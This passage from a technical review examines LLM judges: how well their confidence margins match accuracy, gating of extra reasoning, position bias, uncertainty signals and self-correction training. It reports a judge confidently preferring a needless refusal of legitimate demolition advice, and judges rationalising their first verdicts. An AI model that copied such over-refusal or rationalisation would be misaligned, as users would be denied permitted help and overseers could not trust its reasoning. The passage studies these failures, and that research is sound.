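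Real models show the same split. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained several models to return probabilities without text. The model in their main comparison with the lowest calibration error (0.069) was also the worst at giving higher confidence to questions that came with the necessary evidence than to questions without it (AUROC 0.765). A larger model had a calibration error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.948.

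Zhu and colleagues don't report an AUROC for CAMEL, but their error rates give a rough estimate if we treat the margin only as above or below 5. The estimate is 0.73 on RewardBench, 0.67 on RM-Bench and 0.60 on JudgeBench. The full margins should do somewhat better, because they also rank the cases on each side of the threshold.

CAMEL's calibration is much worse than its ranking. If the judge were calibrated, fewer than 0.7% of the verdicts with a margin above 5 would be wrong. The actual error rate is over four times that limit on RewardBench and 34 times on JudgeBench. Wrong labels inflate these rates, probably most of all on RM-Bench, but the judge is clearly overconfident.

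One likely cause is the training loss. For a correct verdict with a margin of 5, the Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.007, but it keeps falling as the margin grows. Training can therefore keep enlarging the margins of a judge that already gets its training pairs right, even if the judge is less reliable on new pairs.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found similar overconfidence on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. Among pairs where the judge's token probabilities for answer A averaged 98%, A was better only 61% of the time. Extreme verdicts were still more reliable than moderate ones. When the judge gave its favoured answer a probability between 60% and 80%, that answer was better less than half the time.

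Overconfidence is easy to miss on an easy benchmark, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes about RewardBench. A judge that always states 99% confidence but is right 92% of the time has an ECE of seven points, which looks fairly well calibrated. CAMEL's error rates imply that its first verdicts are about 92% accurate on RewardBench but 64% accurate on JudgeBench. At 64% accuracy, a judge that always stated 99% would have an ECE of 35 points.

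Jev's stated probabilities match its accuracy more closely than CAMEL's do, and its developer, TypeSafe, reportedly trained it for that. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,500 RewardBench pairs and 350 JudgeBench pairs. When Jev gave its verdict a probability of at least 90%, which corresponds to a margin of at least 2.2, it was wrong on 2.1% of RewardBench pairs and 6.5% of JudgeBench pairs. CAMEL made more errors than this even above a margin of 5. Jev's probabilities also separated correct verdicts from wrong ones well on RewardBench (AUROC 0.88), but less well on JudgeBench (0.75).

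The right amount of temperature scaling depends on the task, so it is not an easy remedy for overconfidence. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of three tasks on a small labelled sample. The fitted temperatures sharpened Jev's probabilities on RewardBench and softened them on JudgeBench and on HaluEval, a test of whether answers agree with the supplied evidence. On new cases, the adjusted probabilities were better for HaluEval and worse for the other two.

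A gate used on one kind of comparison only needs margins that rank comparisons well by their risk of error. The developer can label a sample, measure the error rate at several thresholds and choose one, even if the margins are not accurate probabilities. Calibration matters when there are no labels for setting the threshold, or when one threshold has to give the same risk of error on chat, mathematics and safety.

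### Confident errors

A gate accepts confident verdicts without reflection, so confident errors would remain even if reflection corrected all the others. At CAMEL's threshold of 5, there were 61 such errors on RewardBench, 877 on RM-Bench and 48 on JudgeBench, which limit the gated judge's accuracy to about 98%, 93% and 92% respectively.

Zhu and colleagues forced the judge to reflect on these errors anyway, to see how many it could correct with more compute. Reflection corrected 10 of the 61 on RewardBench (16%), 385 of the 877 on RM-Bench (44%) and 8 of the 48 on JudgeBench (17%). A coin toss would have corrected about half. On RewardBench and JudgeBench, the judge mostly justified the wrong verdict it had already given.

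These counts leave out the correct verdicts that reflection would have made wrong. The gate accepted about 1,950 correct verdicts on RewardBench, so getting one in 200 of them wrong would cancel out the ten corrections. A higher threshold could help more on RM-Bench, where the 385 recoverable errors are 5.5% of all the verdicts the gate accepted.

Zhu and colleagues describe three recurring types of confident error and give an example of each, but don't say how common each type is.

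The first is over-refusal. In one RewardBench example, a user asks how best to destroy an old building on their property. One answer refuses and suggests renovation, while the other explains how to check for asbestos, get permits and hire a demolition company. The judge preferred the refusal with a margin of 5.62. When it was forced to reflect, its reasoning described the second answer as apparently helpful but treated the word "destroy" as a possible sign of harmful intent, and its verdict stayed the same. The judge had learned too broad a rule about when to refuse, rather than too little about demolition, and it applied the same rule when it reasoned.

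Another type is said to involve subtle preferences about style and completeness, but the example may show a missed factual error instead. In one RM-Bench pair about what to make with dough and cheese, one answer gives ingredients and instructions for six dishes, while the other only lists variations of each. The benchmark labels the recipes as the better answer. The judge chose the list with a margin of 6.87, and chose it again after reflection. The two answers name the same dishes, except that the list has sandwiches in place of calzones, and people make sandwiches from baked bread, not dough. In many RM-Bench chat pairs, the wrong answer is a correct one with an error added, and the sandwiches are probably that error. If so, the judge missed a factual mistake twice.

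The last type is a slip in a long chain of reasoning. In a JudgeBench chemistry question, two answers calculate how much iron(III) hydroxide dissolves in water. Both correctly reach 27s⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻³⁹ and differ only in the final step, taking the fourth root. The judge chose the wrong answer with a margin of 7.50, the largest of the three. During reflection, it calculated the root as about 8.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and corrected its verdict. The better answer also got the root wrong, at 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, but this still led to the correct option. The judge's first verdict was almost certain, even though a judge could hardly tell the two answers apart without doing the arithmetic.

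Selective reflection ought to catch errors like the one in the chemistry case, but the gate missed it because the margin did not indicate that a calculation was needed. In the demolition case, more reasoning would not have helped even if the gate had caught the error, though better training data on refusals probably would.

Misleading style also makes confident errors more common. Li and colleagues tested Jev on RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Jev was wrong on 7.9% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. The AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

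In the worst case, the signal disappears. Li and colleagues also asked Jev whether 200 general chatbot responses contained made-up information, without giving it a source to check them against. Jev agreed with the human labels on only 53.5% of them, though its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold could have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

### The effect of answer order

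Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, and this affects the margin as well as the verdict. In a simple model, let d be the judge's log-odds in favour of answer 1 based on content alone, and let b be a bonus for the answer in first place. The log-odds for answer 1 are then d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second, so the verdict depends on the order whenever b is larger in magnitude than d.

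Suppose answer 2 is slightly better, so that d = −1, and the bonus is 6. The judge picks answer 1 with a margin of 5 when answer 1 comes first, and answer 2 with a margin of 7 when answer 2 comes first. A gate with a threshold of 5 accepts either verdict, although they contradict each other. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the bonus and gives −1, a weak preference for answer 2, so the gate would send the case to reflection.

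Judges differ widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs and found that reversing the order gave inconsistent verdicts in 76% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost no preference in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

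First verdicts may be more prone to position bias than reasoned ones. Lukassen and colleagues compared seven LLM judges, which wrote short explanations, with eight models that, like Jev, return only probabilities. All eight showed position bias even though every prompt said to ignore the order, while the five LLM judges from 2026 showed hardly any. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two groups also differ in training and in the form of the request. But it fits Jayarao and colleagues' finding that reasoning made a judge less sensitive to order.

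If the order of a pair affected only verdicts with small margins, it would do little harm, since the gate would send those cases to reflection anyway. Jev comes close to this. When Li and colleagues reversed 1,850 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, Jev's verdict changed in 46% of cases where its confidence had been below 60%, but in only 3 of 1,293 where it had been at least 90%.

The margin is much less informative for other judges. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 534 JudgeBench pairs. Reversing the order of the answers changed between 32% and 50% of verdicts. On the pairs where the verdict changed, the original verdict was right about half the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the others. The margin was a weak predictor of which verdicts would change, with AUROCs from 0.52 for Llama to 0.74 for the largest Qwen3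 model. These judges wrote brief reasoning before the verdict, which probably made the margin understate their uncertainty, so the margin might be a better predictor when the verdict comes before any reasoning.

Position bias is most extreme when a judge is forced to give a verdict where it would have started with something else. Villuri and colleagues took 924 pairs where a Qwen3 judge would have begun with a token other than a verdict, and compared the probabilities of the two verdict tokens anyway. Swapping the order of the answers changed the result on 90% of these pairs, almost always in favour of the answer shown first. When the same judges could write freely, their verdicts changed on 48%. Forcing a verdict hardly affected accuracy in most of the tests, because the judges were near chance on these pairs either way.

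Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes any overall preference for one position. This doubles the compute needed for the first verdict, but the total is still small next to several hundred tokens of reflection. Accuracy improves modestly. Lukassen and colleagues saw changes of between −0.2 and +3.8 points across their eight models, and Li and colleagues measured a gain of 0.8 points for Jev, with no improvement in AUROC. A judge that often reverses a confident verdict when the order is swapped has more to gain, because averaging turns two confident but contradictory verdicts into a small margin.

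### Training, prompt wording and tone

Fine-tuning can shift all of a judge's margins at once. CAMEL's margins were generally smaller after training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had become more cautious, but they did not test this. When margins shrink, the same threshold sends more cases to reflection, so a developer has to choose the threshold again for each new version of the judge.

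Training can also improve calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B to assign a probability to each possible rating of an answer. Its ECE on RewardBench fell from 26.7 points before training to 5.2 for the best version, while its accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. These probabilities are for ratings of single answers, so the result may not apply to the margin between two verdicts. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to give each answer a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer A, the ideal margin is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, no matter how much the judge knows.

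Rewording a prompt can change a verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and found that rewording reduced their agreement with their own earlier verdicts on all four tasks. When Li and colleagues repeated 96 requests to Jev, none of its verdicts changed, but four changed when they reworded the instructions for 48 cases. No judge they tested had more changes.

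Counting changed verdicts understates the effect on a gate, because a verdict changes only when the log-odds cross zero, while a much smaller shift can move a case across the gate's threshold. Lukassen and colleagues measured these smaller shifts by adding irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. For four kinds of cue, including answer order, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same on 19% to 24% of prompts.

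Most of the cues in that study mainly changed verdicts the model was already unsure of. Among verdicts with a probability below 60%, 30% changed, compared with 3% of those above 90%. Two cues, an emotional tone and an invented citation, also overturned confident verdicts when Lukassen and colleagues added them to the better answer. The emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be justified, because the better answer was originally the clearer of two correct ones, and rewriting it could have made it less clear.

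## Other measures of a judge's uncertainty

A small margin doesn't show why a judge is uncertain. People may disagree about which answer is better (aleatoric uncertainty), or the judge may lack the knowledge to tell (epistemic uncertainty). More compute can't settle a disagreement between people, so a gate that triggers reasoning only when epistemic uncertainty is high should waste less compute.

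### Disagreement and ignorance

Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem, and one answer is funny while the other is sentimental. If half of all people prefer each, even a perfectly informed judge gives each poem 50%, and the margin is zero. Another user asks which setting in a little-known program prevents data loss, and the two answers name different settings. Almost everyone who knows the program would pick the same answer, but a judge with no information about it also gives each answer 50%. A better-informed judge could get the software question right nearly every time, but no judge can predict a random person's choice of poem more than half the time.

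The difference shows up in the variance of the label. Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A, and let the label be one person's choice, with 1 for A and 0 for B. From the judge's point of view,

Var(label) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first term measures disagreement between people, and the second measures the judge's uncertainty about p. For the poem, the judge knows that p is 0.5, so the terms are 0.25 and 0. For the software question, the judge considers p = 0.95 and p = 0.05 equally likely, so the terms are 0.0475 and 0.2025. In both cases, the terms add up to 0.25 and the margin is zero.

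Results from Wu and colleagues on RM-Bench suggest that a gate can trigger a lot of reasoning that does little good. Their 8B judge uses the gap between P(A) and P(B) as one of two signals. It accepted 33% of first verdicts in chat and 27% in code, so it seemed about equally uncertain in both. But reasoning raised accuracy far more in code than in chat. Matters of taste and the many doubtful labels in RM-Bench's chat section may each explain part of this difference.

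Reasoning doesn't resolve all epistemic uncertainty either. In JudgeBench's knowledge section, where the labels come from answer keys, the same gate sent 97% of cases to reasoning, which was slightly less accurate there than the first verdict. A judge can be epistemically uncertain because it hasn't finished a calculation, which reasoning can fix, or because it lacks a fact, which has to come from a judge that knows it.

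### Distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues built a gate that is meant to respond to epistemic uncertainty alone. They trained a pairwise reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,766 preference pairs from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. In a single pass, the model produces a preference and a separate measure of how unfamiliar the pair is. The method, called a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), has five steps.

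1. The model reads the prompt and both answers. Its hidden state at the last token, h, is a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the comparison.
2. A fixed random layer converts h into D = 4,096 new features, φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b). The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π, and neither changes during training. For two pairs with hidden states h and h′, the dot product of their features is approximately exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2), which is near 1 when the hidden states are close and near 0 when they are far apart.
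3. Trained weights β turn the features into a preference score, g = φᵀβ.
4. After training, the developer freezes the model and runs it over the training pairs once more to compute Σ⁻¹ = τI + ∑ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ, where qᵢ is the model's probability for pair i, I is the identity matrix and τ is 0.001. Inverting this matrix gives the posterior covariance Σ, which measures how uncertain β still is in each direction of the feature space.
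5. For a new pair, the uncertainty is u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), with λ = 10, and the final preference score is g / u. If u is above the threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge.

A simplified case shows why u grows with distance. Suppose the features of a new pair have length 1, n training pairs have the same features, and the features of all other training pairs are at right angles to them. If the model gave each of those n pairs a probability of 50%, then φᵀΣφ = 1 / (0.001 + n/4). In that case, u is 1.18 with 100 such pairs, 1.41 with 40, 2.24 with 10, and 100 with none. In practice u varies much less. Moving the threshold from 1.45 to 1.30 raised the share of RewardBench pairs above it from 2% to 43%. As expected, u was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2.

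Spectral normalisation limits how strongly a layer can change its input. Without this limit, the network may give an unfamiliar pair almost the same hidden state as a familiar one, making u low for both. Xu and colleagues apply the limit only in the last of the model's 32 blocks, so earlier blocks can still shrink the difference between the hidden states of such pairs.

The factor qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) also makes u depend on more than distance, because training pairs that the model predicts with high confidence add very little to Σ⁻¹. If the model gave each of the 100 pairs in the example a probability of 99%, u would be 3.3 instead of 1.18, even though the new pair would be just as familiar. The gate uses only u, not g, so it can send a familiar pair with a firm verdict to the stronger judge.

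The gate can also accept a verdict when the model barely favours one answer. With g = 0.1 and u = 1.2, the model gives its favoured answer only a 52% chance, but the gate accepts the verdict because the pair is familiar. This would be right for the poems but wrong for two solutions to a routine sum, which may resemble thousands of training examples and still need working out.

The method suits pairwise models because they estimate only the difference between two answers' scores, which the preference data determine. Scalar models score each answer separately, but only the difference affects the predicted preference. One model might score two answers 3 and 1, while another scores them 8 and 6. The models differ by five points on each answer, yet both give the first answer an 88% chance of being preferred, so the five-point gap doesn't measure uncertainty. Xu and colleagues note that ratings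 of individual answers would solve this problem for scalar models, but that good ratings are scarcer than preferences. Another solution is to train several scalar models and measure how much they disagree about r_A − r_B, where a constant shift in the scores cancels out.

With SNGP, computing u takes well under 1% of the work that the 8B model does for a single token. The SNGP model's accuracy is only slightly lower than an ordinary pairwise model's, at 87.3% against 87.7% on RewardBench and 68.0% against 68.7% on RM-Bench.

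But u is only fairly weakly linked to errors. On their slides, Xu and colleagues report correlations between u and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. The p-values in the paper are tiny mostly because there are thousands of pairs. Given how often the model is right, the correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.69 and 0.64, compared with rough estimates of 0.73 and 0.67 for CAMEL's margin. These figures give no sign that u is the better measure, but they don't show that the margin is better either, because the two judges differ in size and training.

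A fair test would compare u with the size of g, which the same model computes in the same pass. The paper doesn't do this, even in its appendix. Xu and colleagues compare their gate only with sending the same number of pairs at random, and the gate does better. Any signal that tracks errors would beat random selection, so the result doesn't show that separating ignorance from disagreement helps. A dataset with many annotators per pair would allow a better test, because u should stay low on familiar pairs where the annotators split evenly.

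### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model gives the same answer every time it tries a question, the question is probably easy for it. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a generative reward model called E-GRM. The model first generates five answers in parallel with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, E-GRM returns their answer. Otherwise the model writes several chains of reasoning, and a second model, the scorer, picks the best one.

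The same agreement test divides the training data. The model learns to give only the answer on examples where the five answers agree, and to reproduce a teacher model's chain of reasoning and then the answer on the rest. Training then continues with a variant of GRPO, whose reward is the scorer's rating of a preferred response minus its rating of a rejected one, plus a bonus for a correct final answer.

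The scorer gives each chain of reasoning a quality mark between 0 and 1. Its training combines a Huber loss, weighted 0.7, and a hinge loss, weighted 0.3. The Huber loss compares the mark with a reference mark from a person or a teacher model. It equals half the squared error for errors below 0.1 and grows linearly beyond that. An error of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.045, where half the squared error would be 0.125, so a few bad reference marks affect training less. The hinge loss compares two chains and applies whenever the better chain's mark is less than 0.2 above the other's. If the better chain gets 0.65 and the other 0.60, the loss is 0.15.

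Xue and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Version | Accuracy | Compute (trillion operations) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 s |
| Reasoning on every problem | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 s |
| Majority vote instead of the scorer | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 s |
| Baseline generative reward model | 69.1% | 23.7 | 3.6 s |

The scorer adds 5.6 points of accuracy and the gate adds 3.2. By these figures, the gate saves 33% of the compute and 35% of the time, but the paper's text gives 49% and 62%. Removing the gate raises compute by 49%, so the paper may have reported that increase as a saving.

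On another 500 problems in arithmetic, logic and science, E-GRM scored 78.4% in 2.2 seconds per problem. AdaCoT, which estimates solution length, scored 76.8% in 2.9 seconds, and a rule based on words such as "prove" scored 70.5% in 2.1 seconds. The paper also reports 78.4% for both a 14B and a 7B model on MATH, which makes at least one of these figures doubtful. Accuracy in these tests also seems to mean solving the problem rather than judging someone else's answer.

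The 32B version of E-GRM scored 91.5% on RewardBench and 79.2% on RM-Bench. These are good scores, but the paper leaves out RM-R1, which reasons about every case. In Wu and colleagues' tables, the RM-R1 judge of the same size built on an ordinary Qwen model scored 91.4% and 79.1%. Across three model sizes and the eight sections of the two benchmarks, all 24 of E-GRM's scores are within 0.3 points of RM-R1's. Separately trained models would normally differ by more, especially in sections with only a few hundred pairs. The paper doesn't mention this match, so its benchmark scores are weak evidence for the gate.

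Agreement is also a poor signal when there are only two possible verdicts. If a judge picks A with probability p in each run, the chance that at least four of five runs agree is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

The gate would accept 37.5% of the verdicts from a judge that tosses a coin, and 56% at p = 0.7. Agreement is much stronger evidence against guessing on a mathematics problem, where many wrong answers are possible and guesses rarely coincide.

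The repeated runs are also unnecessary for a first verdict. Sampling a single token five times gives a rough estimate of P(A) and P(B), which the judge has already computed exactly. Five samples are too few to distinguish 99.3% from 99.9%, which correspond to margins of 5 and 7. Repeated runs are more useful when a hosted model returns no log-probabilities, or when the judge reasons before its verdict and the final token's probabilities no longer reflect the judge's uncertainty.

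### What the extra generations cost

Xue and colleagues report that checking for agreement adds less than 5% of the time one generation takes. Parallel runs finish at about the same time, but the processors still have to produce every token, so the runs can use much more compute than the delay suggests.

The amount of compute also depends on the version of the gate. The main text describes the five-run test, while the appendix describes a single run without random sampling. If the output of that single run contains no reasoning, the system returns it. Otherwise, the model writes eight more chains and the scorer picks one. That version uses agreement only to divide the training data.

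The table below compares the options, assuming that a direct answer takes 10 tokens and a chain of reasoning takes 900. It also assumes that 58% of MATH problems need no reasoning, which is the paper's figure, and that each of the rest gets eight chains.

| Procedure | Output tokens per case |
|---|---|
| One chain for every case | 900 |
| Eight chains for every case | 7,200 |
| Five direct answers, then eight chains if they disagree | 3,074 |
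| Same, but the five runs also contain reasoning on hard cases | 4,943 |
| One run, then eight chains if it contains reasoning | 3,408 |

E-GRM takes much less compute than writing eight chains for every case, but it uses three to five times as many tokens as writing one. The paper's compute figures probably don't include all of these tokens. A 14B model needs about 28 billion operations per token, so 23.4 trillion operations are enough for roughly 800 tokens, which is about the length of one solution to a competition problem and hardly enough for eight.

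### Probability that leaks to other tokens

Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow Thinking RM takes a second signal from the same output as the margin. Besides the gap between P(A) and P(B), it looks at the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B and averages their negative log-probabilities:

C_T = −(1/20) ∑ log P(token)

A low C_T means that the model assigns more probability to irrelevant tokens, which Wu and colleagues treat as a sign of uncertainty. Computing C_T takes no extra pass through the model.

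C_T depends more on how widely probability is spread across the other tokens than on their total probability. If one other token has a probability of 1% and the remaining 19 have one in ten million each, C_T is 15.5. If all 20 have five in ten million, their total probability is a thousand times smaller, but C_T is lower, at 14.5. The threshold for the 8B judge is 15.1, so by this measure the judge is confident in the first case and unsure in the second. Training also penalises any probability outside A and B, so the amount left there is usually tiny.

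Under the paper's rule, the judge reasons only if both the gap and C_T are below their thresholds. Each threshold is the signal's average over correctly judged training pairs. For the 8B judge, the threshold on the gap is 0.642, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.5. Wu and colleagues compared the combined gate with each signal on its own. Each cell below gives the share of tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in points, relative to reasoning about every case.

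| Judge and benchmark | Combined gate | Gap only | Leakage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RewardBench | 31.2%, −0.05 | 56.9%, −0.18 | 39.8%, −0.95 |
| 4B, RM-Bench | 19.9%, −0.11 | 40.1%, −0.78 | 24.1%, −0.45 |
| 4B, JudgeBench | 6.5%, −0.14 | 29.2%, +0.28 | 7.2%, −0.14 |
| 8B, RewardBench | 39.1%, +0.09 | 57.7%, −0.38 | 42.9%, −0.13 |
| 8B, RM-Bench | 22.3%, −0.34 | 36.5%, −1.03 | 41.0%, −1.57 |
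| 8B, JudgeBench | 6.2%, +0.57 | 28.8%, +1.00 | 14.5%, −0.86 |

These savings don't fit the stated rule. If the judge reasons only when both signals are low, it should reason less often and save more tokens than it would using either signal alone with the same threshold. The combined gate saved fewer tokens in all six comparisons, as would happen if the judge reasoned whenever either signal was low.

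The table also allows an estimate of how the rule would have performed as the paper states it, accepting a verdict if either signal is high. Its savings should equal the sum of the two single-signal savings minus the savings of the combined gate. For the 8B judge, this gives about 61% on RewardBench, 55% on RM-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. The same calculation for accuracy gives changes of −0.6, −2.3 and −0.4 points. A judge using the stated rule should therefore use less compute and be less accurate than the one in the results.

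It is also unclear whether the leakage signal adds anything. The combined gate stays closer to full reasoning on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but it also reasons about more cases, and a gate that used only the gap could do the same with a higher threshold. The ablation doesn't compare the two gates when they reason about the same share of cases. On JudgeBench, the gap alone saved over four times as many tokens as the combined gate and was more accurate for both judges, though the accuracy differences are under half a point and could easily be chance.

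The combined gate catches most of the errors that reasoning could fix. For the 8B judge, it sent 1,459 of 1,523 such errors (96%) to reasoning. However, it sent 61% of all cases to reasoning, and a gate that chose the same share at random would have caught 61% of these errors. The combined gate accepted 5,687 first verdicts, of which 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those.

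### Ensembles, probabilistic reward models and probes

An ensemble estimates the second term of the variance formula directly. The developer trains several reward models with different random seeds or samples of the data, then compares their probabilities for the same pair. If every model gives A about 50%, people probably disagree, but if some give 95% and others 5%, the training data did not determine the answer. The main drawback is that each model needs its own pass. Some ensembles share one base model and give each member a small set of extra weights, which saves memory but not passes. Models with the same data and base can also make the same mistake, so they may agree on a wrong answer. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single model several times, switching off random units on each pass. Xu and colleagues include this option in their released code but report no results for it in their paper.

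A probabilistic reward model predicts a distribution of possible ratings for an answer instead of one number. The ordinal model whose calibration improved with training is an example. A wide distribution can mean either that people disagree about the answer or that the model had too little relevant training data. An ensemble of such models can separate the two. The spread of each model's distribution, averaged across the ensemble, estimates how much people disagree, and the differences between the models' average ratings estimate the uncertainty due to limited data.

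A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, that predicts from a judge's hidden state whether its verdict is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* uses linear probes for this purpose. Like SNGP, a probe reads a hidden state that the judge has already computed, so it adds almost no compute per case. Unlike SNGP, it needs a sample of verdicts labelled right or wrong. From these labels it can learn to predict errors whatever their cause. It might learn, for example, that first verdicts on chemistry calculations are often wrong even when the margin is large. For a gate, the developer could instead train the probe to predict which verdicts reasoning will correct, by running the judge with and without reasoning on the labelled sample. The gate would then skip reasoning on poems and on cases where the judge lacks a fact, because reasoning rarely helps with either.

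### The signals compared

The best signal depends partly on where the extra compute goes. Distance from the training data suits escalation better than reflection, because a different judge's training may cover what the first one's missed. Agreement and the margin suit reflection better, because they also respond to the judge's unfinished calculations. There is little evidence for choosing between these signals. Xu and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues each tested their own signal on their own judge, and none compared it with the plain margin at the same reflection share.

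| Signal | What it detects | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Close calls of any kind | None | Confident errors, and the reason for the doubt |
| SNGP | Pairs unlike the training data | A new output layer and one more run over the training data | Familiar-looking pairs that need a calculation |
| Agreement between runs | Answers that change from run to run | Several generations per case | Mistakes that recur in every run |
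| Token leakage | Probability spread over many irrelevant tokens | None | A large leak to a single token |
| Ensemble | Pairs on which trained models differ | One pass per model | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Probabilistic reward model | A wide range of plausible ratings | Special training | Whether people disagree or the model doesn't know |
| Probe | Patterns that accompanied past errors | A labelled sample of verdicts | Kinds of error missing from the sample |

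## Training a judge to correct its first verdict

A gate that selects the right cases for further reasoning is useless if that reasoning only justifies the judge's first verdict. Reinforcement learning makes reflection much better at correcting errors, but there is little evidence that judges need specific training in overturning their own verdicts.

### Why a judge defends its first verdict

A language model generates each token based on the text so far. Once that text contains a verdict for response A, the most likely continuation is an argument for A, because people usually defend opinions they have stated. A verdict that was only a guess can therefore shape all the reasoning that follows.

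Huang and colleagues made training data for Think-J by training a second model, the critic, to read two answers and a verdict and then write reasoning that leads to that verdict. When the judge is right, the critic argues for the wrong verdict, and when the judge is wrong, it argues for the right one. The judge then learns to make the reasoning for the right verdict more probable and the reasoning for the wrong one less probable. Because models can argue for either verdict, a fluent rationale is weak evidence that a verdict is right. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a similar problem in judges of summaries, which frequently rationalised when the experimenters changed the labels shown to them, though the paper gives no confidence intervals.

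A model's tendency to keep an earlier answer seems to depend on whose answer it is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models were more likely to keep their own earlier answer when they could see it. When the experimenters attributed the answer to another model of similar size, the models changed their minds in 33.2% of cases, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). A developer could try presenting the first verdict as another judge's, which would add almost no compute.

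Training can also encourage a judge to repeat its first verdict. Suppose the first verdict is right 90% of the time, and the reward is +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Repeating the first verdict earns an average reward of 0.8. Careful reasoning that is right 92% of the time earns 0.84, so learning to reason raises the average reward by only 0.04.

### Self-correction before adaptive judges

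Early chatbots often made their answers worse when they tried to correct them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the Think-J team) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

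GPT-3.5's main problem was that it failed to identify which answers needed changing, rather than that it changed too few. It kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, but when it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Being asked to look for problems may have led it to change correct answers. When the team used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Like the oracle ceiling, that score overstates what a real gate could achieve.

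In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind improved self-correction with a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each problem in the MATH competition set twice, without telling it whether its first attempt was right. The table compares SCoRe with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given outputs.

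| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions followed by right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Same, plus right solutions followed by right ones | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In the third row, the model simply repeated its first attempt, so no second attempt changed a result. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It improved both attempts but did not increase the second attempt's gain over the first. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can score equally well on the training problems by learning to correct a poor first attempt or by learning to get the first attempt right and then repeat it.

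Another weakness of fine-tuning was that the mistakes in the training data came from an earlier version of the model. As training went on, the model got better at correcting that fixed set of mistakes and worse at correcting its own.

SCoRe has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, with a strong penalty for moving the first attempt away from what the original model would write. This forces the model to improve by changing its answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

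bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus adds α when the model corrects a mistake, subtracts α when it spoils a correct answer and is zero when the result stays the same. The second attempt improved on the first by 4.4 points with the full method, but only by 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

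Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The share of answers that went from correct to wrong was 14.4 percentage points lower with SCoRe than with the original model, while the share that went from wrong to correct was only 1.2 points higher. Corrections contributed more on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where SCoRe corrected 15.2% of programs and broke 3.0%, for a net gain of 12.2 points.

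Later reasoning models check their own work without being asked, and this now tends to help slightly. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight such models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, wrote after reaching their first candidate answer on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of the later checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The checks used 17% to 48% of all tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

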